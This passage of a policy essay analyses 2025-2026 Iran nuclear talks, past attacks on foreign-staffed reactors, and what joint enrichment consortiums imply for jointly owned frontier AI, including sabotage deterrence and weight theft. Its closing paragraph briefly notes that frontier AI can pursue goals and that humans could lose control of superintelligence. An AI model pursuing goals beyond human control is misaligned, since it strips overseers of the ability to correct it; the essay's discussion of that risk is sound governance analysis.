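By late August, Trump had lost interest in reviving the June deal on its original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel. Iran nevertheless proposed in September to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party (Harisi, 2026, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*).

The most detailed plan since the memorandum came from Pakistan and Qatar. Al Arabiya, a Saudi news channel, reported in November that Washington had agreed to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent on its own territory. Iran would dilute its 60 percent uranium, perhaps with another country's help, readmit IAEA inspectors, and receive $6 billion to $9 billion of its frozen money. The terms, as Weiss relays them, include no foreign owners or managers, so Iran would have regained the enrichment level of the 2015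 deal in its own plant.

Statements from Tehran soon cast doubt on the report:

- **11 November:** Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, says enriched uranium will not leave the country, in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.
- **15 November:** Iran's foreign ministry denies holding recent nuclear talks or planning to suspend or reduce enrichment, according to Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026).
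- **21 November:** Araghchi is open to a deal on the stockpile if it stays in Iran and suits Iran's needs, according to El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026). Mediators warn that they cannot rule out renewed escalation.

The same month, a senior Iranian official said that Iran had sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after the United States met Iran's conditions, according to Arab News' *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US*. The conditions included lifting the naval blockade of Iranian ports and ending the war on all fronts. Washington wanted any initial negotiations to cover the nuclear programme. Iran has not published the proposal. It could include a consortium, but no official has said that it does. On 1 December, Qatar was still trying to restart the talks.

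### What attacking during talks did to the bargaining

Threats may have helped bring Iran to the table. Iran offered more in February 2026, as American forces gathered, than it had in May 2025, when it proposed to keep enriching without a break. This fits Bas and Coe's finding that a state agrees to stop only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. But the state must also believe that accepting a deal will prevent the attack, and Iran had much less reason to believe this after being attacked twice during negotiations.

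In May, Iran demanded that its exported uranium be returned if Washington quit the agreement, and it later insisted that the blockade end before any nuclear discussion. These demands showed that Iran wanted either to receive benefits first or to be able to reverse its concessions. Shared control offers little of either, because a host that has admitted foreign managers and closed its own plants cannot quickly undo those steps. A partner government could also use its staff to learn where the centrifuges and scientists are, and an Iranian leadership whose predecessor had died in an air strike would take that risk seriously.

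Despite the attacks, Iran offered to send uranium to a third country in May and again in September, after months of war. Its refusal in November may have been a bargaining position or the result of disagreement within its new leadership. Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded his father, approved the June memorandum but said he had a "different view" of what it should contain. Iran also had more leverage than before, because closing the Strait of Hormuz hurt the world economy and gave Iran something other than enrichment to trade.

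After the war, the United States softened its demand from a permanent ban on enrichment to a 20-year suspension, then a 15-year one, and possibly to allowing 3.67 percent enrichment in Iran. This made a consortium less useful as a compromise, because a temporary suspension needs no partners, site or shared technology.

The war also made partners harder to find. Iran's retaliation reached the Gulf states it had wanted as co-owners in 2025. In August Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan and Turkey under which an armed attack on one counts as an attack on all. Saudi officials had not given up on a settlement with Iran, and in October they asked Trump to allow more time for diplomacy. But if Saudi Arabia invested in an Iranian plant, it would now have to send engineers to a country that had recently fired on its neighbours and that the United States and Israel had bombed twice during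 negotiations.

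## Whether a foreign stake would have stopped the attacks

Foreign partners might protect a plant from attack because the threatening state doesn't want to kill their citizens, or because it trusts them to prevent a bomb. The closest evidence comes from reactors in Iraq, Syria and Iran that foreigners built, supplied or staffed. Europe's jointly owned enrichment plants don't test this, since nobody was threatening to bomb them.

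### Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq two research reactors, later known as Osirak, for a site near Baghdad. France owned no share in them, but it built them and supplied the fuel. Reiter writes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that French technicians were on site continuously and filed daily reports, while IAEA inspectors were due to visit every two to four weeks. France could therefore observe the plant more closely than most shareholders could.

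France also took secret precautions. In July 1980 a French official told American diplomats that France irradiated the enriched uranium before shipping it, which made it unusable in a weapon. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) describes the American documents that record this. France could not announce some of its measures because the Iraqis did not know about them. It is unclear whether anyone told Israel about them, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*. If no one did, they could not have reassured Israel.

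Reiter argues that the French presence would probably have prevented Iraq from making a bomb at Osirak. To produce enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraqi staff would have had to move uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without the foreign technicians noticing. The reactor would also have used more fuel than research required, and France could have cut off the fuel supply. Iraq had received about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium, less than half the amount usually assumed to be needed for a bomb.

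Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who doubted that inspections would work. Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, saying that war damage made the site unsafe. A wartime blackout could also have made cameras useless. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed during those months and had access to the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

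Governments also disagreed about how much plutonium the larger reactor could make in a year. The CIA estimated about 1 kg, Iraq 2 kg, France 4 kg and Israel 8 kg. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, which would have taken five years at the CIA's estimated rate and less than eight months at Israel's. France knew the reactor best, but because France was selling it, Israel had no reason to accept the French estimate.

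Iran attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor before Israel did. In 1977 Israel had proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. That changed when Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. Within days, Iranian aircraft returning from another raid hit the site, causing minor damage. The CIA recorded the attack in its daily report of 1 October, reproduced in Unredacted's *Document Friday When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012).

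The foreign staff did affect the timing of Israel's raid on Sunday 7 June 1981. The Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981) says that the air force chose a Sunday because it expected the 100 to 150 foreign experts to be away on the Christian day of rest. It adds that no foreign expert was hurt.

*Political fallout from Israeli strike on Baghdad reactor spreads around the globe*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that French officials contradicted both points. They said their technicians worked on Sundays, and most had finished for the day and gone back to quarters 500 metres away. The raid killed a French engineer and ten Iraqi soldiers. In Kroeger's (1981) *Recap of Israel’s Attack on Iraq’s Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981*, a French worker who watched from a café said the Israelis had timed the raid perfectly to limit deaths.

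Israel also had reason to attack that summer because it expected the reactor to start up in July or September. It wrote in its letter that no Israeli government could consider bombing a running reactor, because the fallout would harm tens of thousands of people in Baghdad. The French engineers' progress on the reactor therefore brought the attack closer.

The partnership also exposed France to attack at home. In April 1979 saboteurs blew up the reactor core near Toulon, three days before the French were due to ship it. According to Time's *Attack*, the French suspected Israel's intelligence service, and French sources believed that Israelis had warned French scientists and technicians to stay out of Iraq.

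After the 1981 raid, France condemned Israel and withdrew all but a skeleton staff, but its prime minister stressed that President François Mitterrand would still visit Israel as planned. France never rebuilt the reactor, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. Israel's statement had accused "two European Governments" of helping Iraq work towards a bomb in return for oil, so Israel saw France and Italy as part of the threat and did not regard their presence as a safeguard.

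People still disagree about how much the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Reiter thinks the raid may have strengthened Saddam Hussein's commitment to getting a bomb, and American intelligence analysts raised the same possibility that August. If they were right, Israel destroyed a site that foreigners were watching closely and drove the work to places they could not see.

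### Bushehr

On 24 March 1984, Iraq first bombed the Bushehr power station, which West Germany had helped Iran build. Iraq attacked it several more times, despite an IAEA resolution against attacks on nuclear installations. Fuhrmann places the raids within a wider campaign against Iranian industry, so Iraq's main purpose was probably not to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. He cites a 1987 trade journal headline reporting that one raid had killed a West German nuclear official. A week later, the same journal described the prospect of further construction as remote.

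The Bushehr power station, which Russia built and fuelled, was operating in June 2025 and escaped damage. Vladimir Putin said during the war that more than 200 Russians worked there and that Israel's leaders had agreed to keep them safe. Bushehr is the closest any case comes to showing that a foreign partner can protect a site. Russia is nuclear-armed, Israel wanted to stay on reasonable terms with it, and the assurance came while Israel was bombing other nuclear sites.

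But Israel had good reasons to spare Bushehr even without the Russians there. A damaged power reactor can release radioactive material over a wide area. The Republic of Agora (2025) warns that such contamination is unpredictable, may reach the attacker's own side, and could widen a war if it spreads to another country. Bushehr was also of little use for a bomb, because Russia takes back the spent fuel.

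The attacks on Iran's other reactors suggest that the risk of releasing radiation mattered more than the Russian staff. Israel bombed the unfinished reactor near Arak, which contained no nuclear material, but not the Tehran Research Reactor, which was running without a foreign operator. Bushehr was also unfinished when Iraq bombed it in the 1980s.

The table also includes the Syrian reactor at al Kibar, which North Korea helped to build and Israel bombed before it started up.

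| Site and attacker | Foreign partner | People on site | Warning or assurance | Damage | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1980, Iran | France, with Italian suppliers | French technicians | None reported | Minor | Some French technicians stayed |
| Osirak, 1981, Israel | France, with Italian suppliers | 100 to 150 foreigners | Reported warnings to French staff | Main reactor destroyed | France withdrew most staff and did not rebuild |
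| Bushehr, 1984–87, Iraq | West Germany | At least one West German official | IAEA resolution against such attacks | Repeated damage to an unfinished plant | Construction stalled |
| Al Kibar, 2007, Israel | North Korea | Not known | None reported | Heavy | Syria bulldozed the site |
| Bushehr, June 2025, not attacked | Russia | More than 200 Russians, according to Putin | Israeli assurance, according to Putin | None | Russians kept working there |

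These cases show that foreign staff do not guarantee a site's safety, but not how often their presence prevents an attack, because a government that considers bombing a site and decides against it may leave no public record. None of the foreign partners owned a share of the site, and none was a close ally of the attacker. A plant with American owners would be different, and there is no historical example of one.

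Putting Russian engineers in Natanz would not have made it as risky to bomb as the Bushehr reactor. An enrichment plant has no reactor core, and the uranium gas in its centrifuges is mainly a chemical danger to people nearby. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to nuclear power stations but does not mention enrichment plants.

### Larger studies of attacks

The best-known statistical study is *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010). They collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, then tested which conditions made either more likely. Including attacks that governments considered but did not carry out partly makes up for the missing cases of restraint.

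They found that three conditions raised the risk:

- The two states had fought each other before.
- The state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- The two governments had different foreign policy interests.

The estimate for past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is very uncertain. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same figure. This confirms the calculation but doesn't check the original classification of each case.

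Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. States would accept serious consequences if they thought a rival's bomb was threatening enough. This weakens the case that a consortium would deter an attack by making the consequences worse for the attacker. Israel and Iran meet all three conditions that raise the risk of an attack, and joint ownership would change none of them.

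The study did not measure foreign ownership, so it isn't a direct test. In some individual cases, concern about the reaction did weigh against an attack. India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because officials feared condemnation. George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that bombing Syria without warning would have caused "severe blowback". Fuhrmann gives both examples, but notes that many such factors made no significant difference in the statistical analysis.

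Fuhrmann's discussion of why raids succeed raises another problem for a consortium. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility, so Israel could set back the programme by destroying a single building. Iran had several, which made success less likely. A consortium that closed Iran's other plants and moved all enrichment to one declared site would make a bomb harder to build, but it would also give an attacker a simpler target. Iran would be right to ask for something in return for accepting that risk.

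A later dataset by Horschig (2024), in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, lists 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942, including covert operations. Assassination is the most common method, ahead of air strikes, sabotage and cyberattacks. Seven attacks came after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than in any earlier two-year period. Covert attacks are easy to miss, so part of the rise may come from better reporting.

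If foreign staff made bombing harder, an attacker could turn to other methods, such as assassination or the kind of sabotage carried out in France in 1979. An article from Georgia Tech notes that states had usually killed individual nuclear scientists in secret, but in June 2025 Israel killed several openly and bombed their workplaces in the same operation. A foreign stake in an enrichment plant would not have protected Iranian scientists in their homes.

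Horschig also finds that other governments mostly just condemn an attack verbally, and that their response depends on whether the attacked state speaks up. Joint ownership could strengthen that response a little, because several governments would have lost property and would probably complain. In 1981 France complained and the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel, but the reactor was never rebuilt.

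### What the attackers said they were attacking

In June 2025 Israel's army announced a pre-emptive offensive against Iran's nuclear programme, as quoted in The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?*. "Preventive" is more accurate, since Iran was not about to strike with a nuclear weapon, and The Loop interprets Benjamin Netanyahu's speech in that sense. Israel's targets were broader than the announcement suggested and included senior commanders of the Revolutionary Guards.

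American officials gave more reasons in 2026. On 4 March Donald Trump claimed that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Iran's missiles and drones would shield it while it practised nuclear blackmail. Trump had also said that Iranian missiles would soon be able to reach the United States. Davenport points out that American intelligence agencies thought Iran could have such a missile by 2035 if it decided to build one.

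Iran's government was a target too. On 13 February Trump said regime change would be the best thing that could happen, and the attack two weeks later killed Ali Khamenei.

| Stated or apparent aim | Evidence | Met by a consortium abroad? | Met by a consortium in Iran? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End or limit enrichment | Israel's 2025 announcement; American demands in both years | Yes, if Iran closed its own plants | Only for a government that accepted some enrichment |
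| Remove the stockpile | American demands, February 2026 | Only with a separate term | Only with a separate term |
| Stop weapons work | Attacks on scientists, 2025; Trump and Witkoff, 2026 | No, though wider inspections would help | No, though wider inspections would help |
| Destroy missiles | Trump and Hegseth, 2026 | No | No |
| Weaken allied armed groups | American complaints, left to regional talks in 2026 | No | No |
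| Change the government | Trump, February 2026; the killing of Khamenei | No | No |

A consortium outside Iran, combined with a deal to remove the stockpile, would have met the first two aims. Wider inspections could have partly met the third. None of the designs addressed missiles, allied groups or the government.

The missile threat looks like an afterthought among the public reasons for the war. Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said the United States had deliberately left missiles and allied groups for Iran to discuss with its neighbours, then complained that Iran had made no effort to start those talks. Davenport asks why Washington would leave missiles to others if it saw them as a threat that justified war. If they were a pretext, Iran could not have prevented the attack by offering to limit them, but if the concern was sincere, a nuclear agreement would not have been enough.

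### Israel outside the agreement

Israel had no seat in any of the proposed consortiums, and probably could not have had one, since Iran does not recognise it. It would have had to judge the plant using its own intelligence and whatever the partners chose to share. This worked badly at Osirak, where France kept its best precautions secret and Israel thought the reactor could make twice as much plutonium as France thought it could.

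Partners could avoid that mistake by passing monitoring data to Israel through Washington. Iran would object strongly, because a record of where the centrifuges are and who works on them would also help Israel plan an attack. As a compromise, the partners might give Israel totals, such as how much uranium went in and came out, without names or floor plans. The totals would help Israel detect diversion from the joint plant but would not help it find a covert one.

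Israel's acceptance would therefore have depended heavily on whether the United States could restrain it. The American record of restraining Israel is mixed. In December 1980 the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, told Prime Minister Menachem Begin that Washington was pressing France and Italy to reconsider their work in Iraq. He warned that an attack would be a severe setback to peace, according to Shafaq News. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor six months later. Ronald Reagan suspended some arms sales and helped Iraq draft a UN condemnation, but one of his officials urged him not to antagonise Israel.

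In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush declined, and Israel destroyed it without him.

American refusals had more effect in Iran's case. Netanyahu reportedly made the case for war to Bush, Barack Obama and Joe Biden, who all turned him down, and Israel did not attack Iran's enrichment plants from the air during their presidencies. In Iraq and Syria, Israel had needed no American help to destroy a single above-ground reactor in each country. Iran was farther away and could retaliate, and Israel had no bomb that could reach the underground halls at Fordow.

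Trump also held Netanyahu back during the 2025 talks, but in June Israel started the war alone and the United States then joined. Israel may have learned that it could count on American help to finish a war it started.

American engineers in the plant would have given Washington a much stronger reason to say no to an Israeli attack. France's relations with Israel mattered, but Israel depended on the United States for aircraft, weapons and diplomatic support. Even so, Israel could have asked Washington to withdraw the engineers, or timed the attack for when they were away, as it did with the French. Their presence would have protected the plant only as long as an American president wanted to keep them there.

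### Could a consortium have prevented either war?

The argument that a foreign stake could have stopped the attacks is much stronger for June 2025 than for February 2026. Those most likely to make it are the people who have proposed shared plants, such as Thomson and Forden or von Hippel and Mousavian. Reiter's account of Osirak supports their confidence in foreign managers, since he shows how hard it would have been for Iraq to cheat in front of resident technicians who controlled the fuel.

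If Iran had accepted the American offer of 31 May 2025, including the reported term on its 60 percent uranium, it would have idled its underground plants and given up the material that could yield a bomb within days. A breakout would have taken months. Israel would have lost its most urgent argument for attacking, and Trump would have had a signed agreement to defend.

Ron Dermer, Netanyahu's adviser, supported this view when he traced the June attack to the American exit from the 2015 deal. That deal included no foreign ownership, which suggests that agreed limits and American support for them restrain Israel more than shared ownership does. The consortium would have mattered mainly by making an agreement possible, which it did not do.

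Fuhrmann's work gives the best reason to doubt that a deal would have kept Israel from attacking for long. He argues that rivals with a history of conflict assume the worst, so inspections and other signals of peaceful intent may fail to convince them. IAEA safeguards at Osirak did not persuade Israel that the reactor was peaceful. Israel would surely also have counted any centrifuges in Iran as machines Iran could one day seize, as Nephew and Clawson do.

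Another obstacle was that a plant would have taken years to build, and Israel would have had to tolerate enrichment in Iran until the plant opened. Iran's leaders would have wanted to know what would protect them when the interim terms ended.

A consortium had very little chance of preventing war in February 2026 if Trump had already decided on it, as Davenport thinks likely. By one account, Netanyahu presented Trump with a plan on 11 February to kill Iran's leaders and bring down its government, and Trump approved it on 26 February, the day of the last talks in Geneva. If that account is right, the negotiators were discussing enrichment levels that day, but the war Trump approved had a different purpose.

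The likely partners were not united against an attack either. Gulf leaders had warned Trump against striking Iran in 2025, but early in 2026 Saudi Arabia's defence minister reportedly told American officials that not attacking also carried risks. A consortium gives its host some protection when the partners' governments will argue against war. Saudi Arabia was on nearly every list of proposed owners, but Iran could not have been sure that the Saudi government would do so.

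## What does and does not transfer to jointly owned AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems with vast amounts of computing power, or compute, from specialised chips in large data centres. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how a system behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the system.

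Some researchers fear that frontier AI could lead to preventive attacks like those on Iran. If one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead, a rival might sabotage or bomb its data centres. Others have proposed joint AI projects, partly in the hope of making such rivalry less hostile.

### The fear of a rival's lead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that might use superintelligence to gain dominance, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which each side could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM a state would act before its rival's project succeeded.

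*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), written three months after the first bombing of Iran's plants, compares sabotage of a rival's AI project to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Hendrycks and Khoja think the clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. A state that did this first might develop weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and those rivals could not trust its promise not to use them. This is Fearon's commitment problem with a larger and possibly faster shift in power.

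Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since they are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in their essay that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage. David Abecassis objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

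Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state that halts its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Iran faced a similar choice when the United States demanded zero enrichment. A joint project could answer this objection because a state that gave up its national project would still have a share in the joint one.

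Sabotage also has to remain possible for the threat to work. If frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other interference, states could threaten them only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds that rivals would need a clear view of each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let foreign governments in.

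Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead states to accept inspections and enforceable agreements. The Iranian record gives some reason to doubt this, because inspectors lost access to the bombed sites after June 2025 and the next round of talks ended in another war. A state whose data centres had been sabotaged might also refuse inspections when its rivals most wanted them. But unlike Iran, which could not threaten its attackers' nuclear programmes, two AI powers could threaten each other's projects.

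### Joint projects with and without the rival

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, grow as results justified more investment, and eventually absorb the members' other frontier projects. Members would gain access to advanced chips, and training would take place at heavily secured sites. Belfield thinks such a project could be more legitimate and less adversarial than one run by a single state or company. Agreements with adversaries would come in the last phase.

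A partnership among allies might reassure its members about the United States, much as Urenco was partly meant to reassure Europeans about West Germany. It would do less to reassure China, which would see its main rival pooling money, chips and researchers with other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a bid for a monopoly invites attack, and by that reasoning an allied project could make sabotage more likely until its members reached an agreement with China.

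Some proposals would include rivals from the start. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who revive the Baruch Plan's idea of international control. They also suggest an "NPT+", under which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, follow rules on its use and share the benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory.

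Barnett and Scher would prefer an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI development until researchers understand how to control frontier systems. A halt would include the rival without requiring the two sides to build anything together. It would still need much of the same monitoring as a joint project, because each state would want to know that the other had stopped.

The earlier model of preventive attack shows why including the rival could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state puts its loss from a rival's dominance at 1,000. An open attack would halve the chance of that outcome but cause the state a loss of 200, because the rival has nuclear weapons. Sabotage would reduce the chance by only a tenth but cause a loss of 20.

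| Rival's project | Action | Chance without action | Chance after action | Benefit | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Open attack | 0.30 | 0.15 | 150 | 200 | No attack |
| National | Sabotage | 0.30 | 0.27 | 30 | 20 | Sabotage |
| Joint | Sabotage | 0.15 | 0.135 | 15 | 20 | No sabotage |

In this example, fear of retaliation already prevents an open attack on the national project, so the joint project helps by removing the motive for sabotage, provided that it halves the chance of one partner gaining dominance. If better security made sabotage impossible, a state that put its loss above about 1,333 would openly attack the national project. A joint project that excluded the rival would not change these figures in its favour.

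### Comparing enrichment with frontier AI

| Part of the arrangement | Uranium enrichment | Frontier AI | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger line | Share of uranium-235 | Training compute or test results | Partly |
| Site | One plant in a host state | Large data centres, with users anywhere | Partly |
| Restricted access | Black-box centrifuges | Use of a model without its weights | Well |
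| Breakaway | Seizing the plant | Copying the weights | Badly |
| Hidden work | Covert plant | Hidden or more efficient training | Partly |
| Removing the danger | Shipping out or diluting uranium | No reliable equivalent for weights or knowledge | Badly |

### Finding a danger line

Inspectors can measure the share of uranium-235 in a sample and use it to calculate how much more work it would take to reach weapons grade. AI has no comparable scale, so regulators often use training compute instead, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), because developers may learn what a system can do only after they have trained or even released it. According to Belfield, a common threshold for closer scrutiny by 2024 was 10²⁶ FLOP, five times his figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

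Compute is a measure of effort, like separative work. But better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability, whereas better engineering ideas don't reduce the separative work needed for a bomb. If, for illustration, the compute needed fell to a third each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. To keep that capability out of reach, partners would have to cut their compute limit to a third of its previous level every year.

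Belfield expects regulators to raise the threshold over time so that it applies only to the few largest systems. This is a sensible way to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, but it would be a poor way to reassure a rival that feared a particular capability, because each year more developers could reach that capability while staying below the threshold.

Partners could test capabilities directly instead. Tests come closer to measuring what a rival fears, but the rival would need access to unreleased models and confidence that the testers had not missed or hidden anything. Governments' estimates of how much plutonium the Osirak reactor could make differed by a factor of eight, even though its design was known. Recursive self-improvement might take anywhere from days to years, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

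### Data centres and access from abroad

Rivals would find a data centre for frontier training far more easily than Western intelligence agencies found Fordow. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, such sites contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, which he compares to the demand of a city of a million people.

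The state hosting a jointly owned AI project would still control the building, the power supply and the border. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to agree to put the project in the other's territory. Von Hippel and Mousavian suggested putting Iran's enrichment in a neutral country, but a neutral country hosting the world's most capable AI might be unable to protect it from either partner.

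The partners could divide the chips between their territories so that neither could train a frontier system alone. This would require reliable training across distant sites, but Belfield warns that advances in distributed training would weaken controls based on compute, since a developer would no longer need to gather so many chips in one visible place.

Location matters less for using a model than for training it. A partner can send questions over a network and receive answers without having the weights, as in black-box operation. This protects the technology better than black-box centrifuges in Iran would have, because the machine isn't on the partner's soil. But the partner can still use the model's answers to help train another model.

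A partner in jointly owned AI would depend on the operator more than a buyer of reactor fuel depends on its supplier, because it could not stockpile answers in advance the way a country can stockpile fuel. The operator could cut off access immediately and might be able to read the partner's requests, which few armed forces would tolerate.

In July 2026 the United States was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (Quartz, 2026), and Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's most capable models. A partner would want guarantees covering such restrictions before it closed its own project.

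### Copying the weights

If Iran had seized a jointly owned enrichment plant, its partners would have known as soon as it expelled their engineers. A state that copied the weights of a jointly owned AI model would leave the originals in place, so its partners might not notice. It could prepare to break away while its staff kept working normally at the joint site.

Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 no AI company met the third level, which would probably stop criminal groups and insiders. Stopping a leading state's intelligence service is harder still. In a project that included a rival, some of the insiders would work for that rival. After Abdul Qadeer Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, Pakistan still had years of engineering to do, whereas copied model weights can work immediately on suitable chips.

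Hatz reports Ord's finding that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. Ord expects important AI ideas to leak at a similar rate.

Equal access to the model would make stealing it less attractive, but a partner might still want a copy that it could change without the others' consent. One proposed safeguard is modelled on permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, also reviewed by Hatz, suggests that sharing complex safeguards requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side may reveal secrets to the other. Rivals that needed such a lock would have little of that trust.

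A partner with stolen weights would still need chips to run and improve the model, so breakout time would depend mostly on how much compute that partner controlled outside the joint project. Limiting the project's own data centre would do little to lengthen it if each partner had a larger one at home.

A departing partner could also publish the model's weights. Inspectors might eventually recover uranium from a seized plant, because it is a physical stock, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues identify this as a danger with no direct nuclear parallel.

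### Hidden training and rented chips

Inspectors could monitor the supply of advanced chips. Many steps in making them involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list, according to Belfield. Governments could give every advanced chip an identity number, record its owner and make random checks. Baker, whose study of arms control Hatz reviews, thinks verification could become manageable if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods early.

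Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. They also have so many other uses that finding a large number of them proves little. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were being used for without seeing a company's or an army's secrets. Belfield mentions a proposal to send chips coded challenges that they could respond to promptly only if they were not being used for an unreported training run.

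A covert enrichment plant would need far less time if it started with Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Copied or published model weights could give a hidden AI project a similar head start, because its developers could skip most of the original training. Better algorithms would also let them use a smaller site.

A hidden AI project might not need its own site, because developers can rent chips in another country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspectors of a joint project would therefore have to look for undeclared data centres and also know who was using the declared ones.

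### What a state cannot hand back

Iran could have sent its uranium enriched to 60 percent abroad or diluted it, and inspectors could have weighed what it handed over. A state that agreed to delete an AI model could not prove that it had kept no copy, and its researchers would still remember how they trained it.

Like AI researchers, Iran's engineers would have kept their knowledge, but they could not have made a bomb without uranium. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium in AI because inspectors can count, move and switch them off. Removing chips would delay AI development less if algorithms kept improving, so an agreement would need to cover replacement chips and revise its limits regularly.

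### Where the analogy is weakest

Iran was much weaker than the states that attacked it. The United States and China can each build frontier AI alone and retaliate with nuclear weapons. Neither can easily force the other into a joint project. It is also less clear that damaging conflict would follow without a deal, which is Bas and Coe's condition for reaching one.

The strength of China and the United States could also help an agreement last, because each could punish the other for breaking it. Iran had little power to punish the United States for leaving the 2015 deal. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Hatz reports that they doubt a similar AI agreement is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI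 stable.

By one account, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American nuclear dominance. A joint AI project with American chips, American operators and model weights in American custody would invite the same objection from China. Iran raised a milder version of that objection in the talks over Russia's joint venture.

A lead in AI also differs from reactor fuel, which a country can buy and use just as well if its neighbour has fuel too. The lead is valuable only because others are behind. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

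A joint project with equal access could therefore reassure the United States and China if both mainly fear falling behind. But equal access would deny a lead to a state that wants one, so no safeguard on the weights would make the offer attractive to it. A government may have both motives, and its rival will have trouble telling which matters more.

Joint ownership of AI is also harder because private companies lead frontier AI, whereas the states in the Iranian talks controlled most of the relevant nuclear technology or could regulate it closely. A consortium that closed Iran's national plants would have needed the consent of one government and its nuclear agency, but a joint AI project that replaced national ones would have to take over or shut down the main work of some very powerful companies.

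Frontier AI may also endanger its owners because, unlike enriched uranium, it can pursue goals. Barnett and Scher think humans would probably lose control of superintelligence if developers built it soon. Joint ownership might slow a race and leave more time for safety research, but it would not make the system controllable. If every major power had a share, none would be left outside with a strong reason to stop the project.

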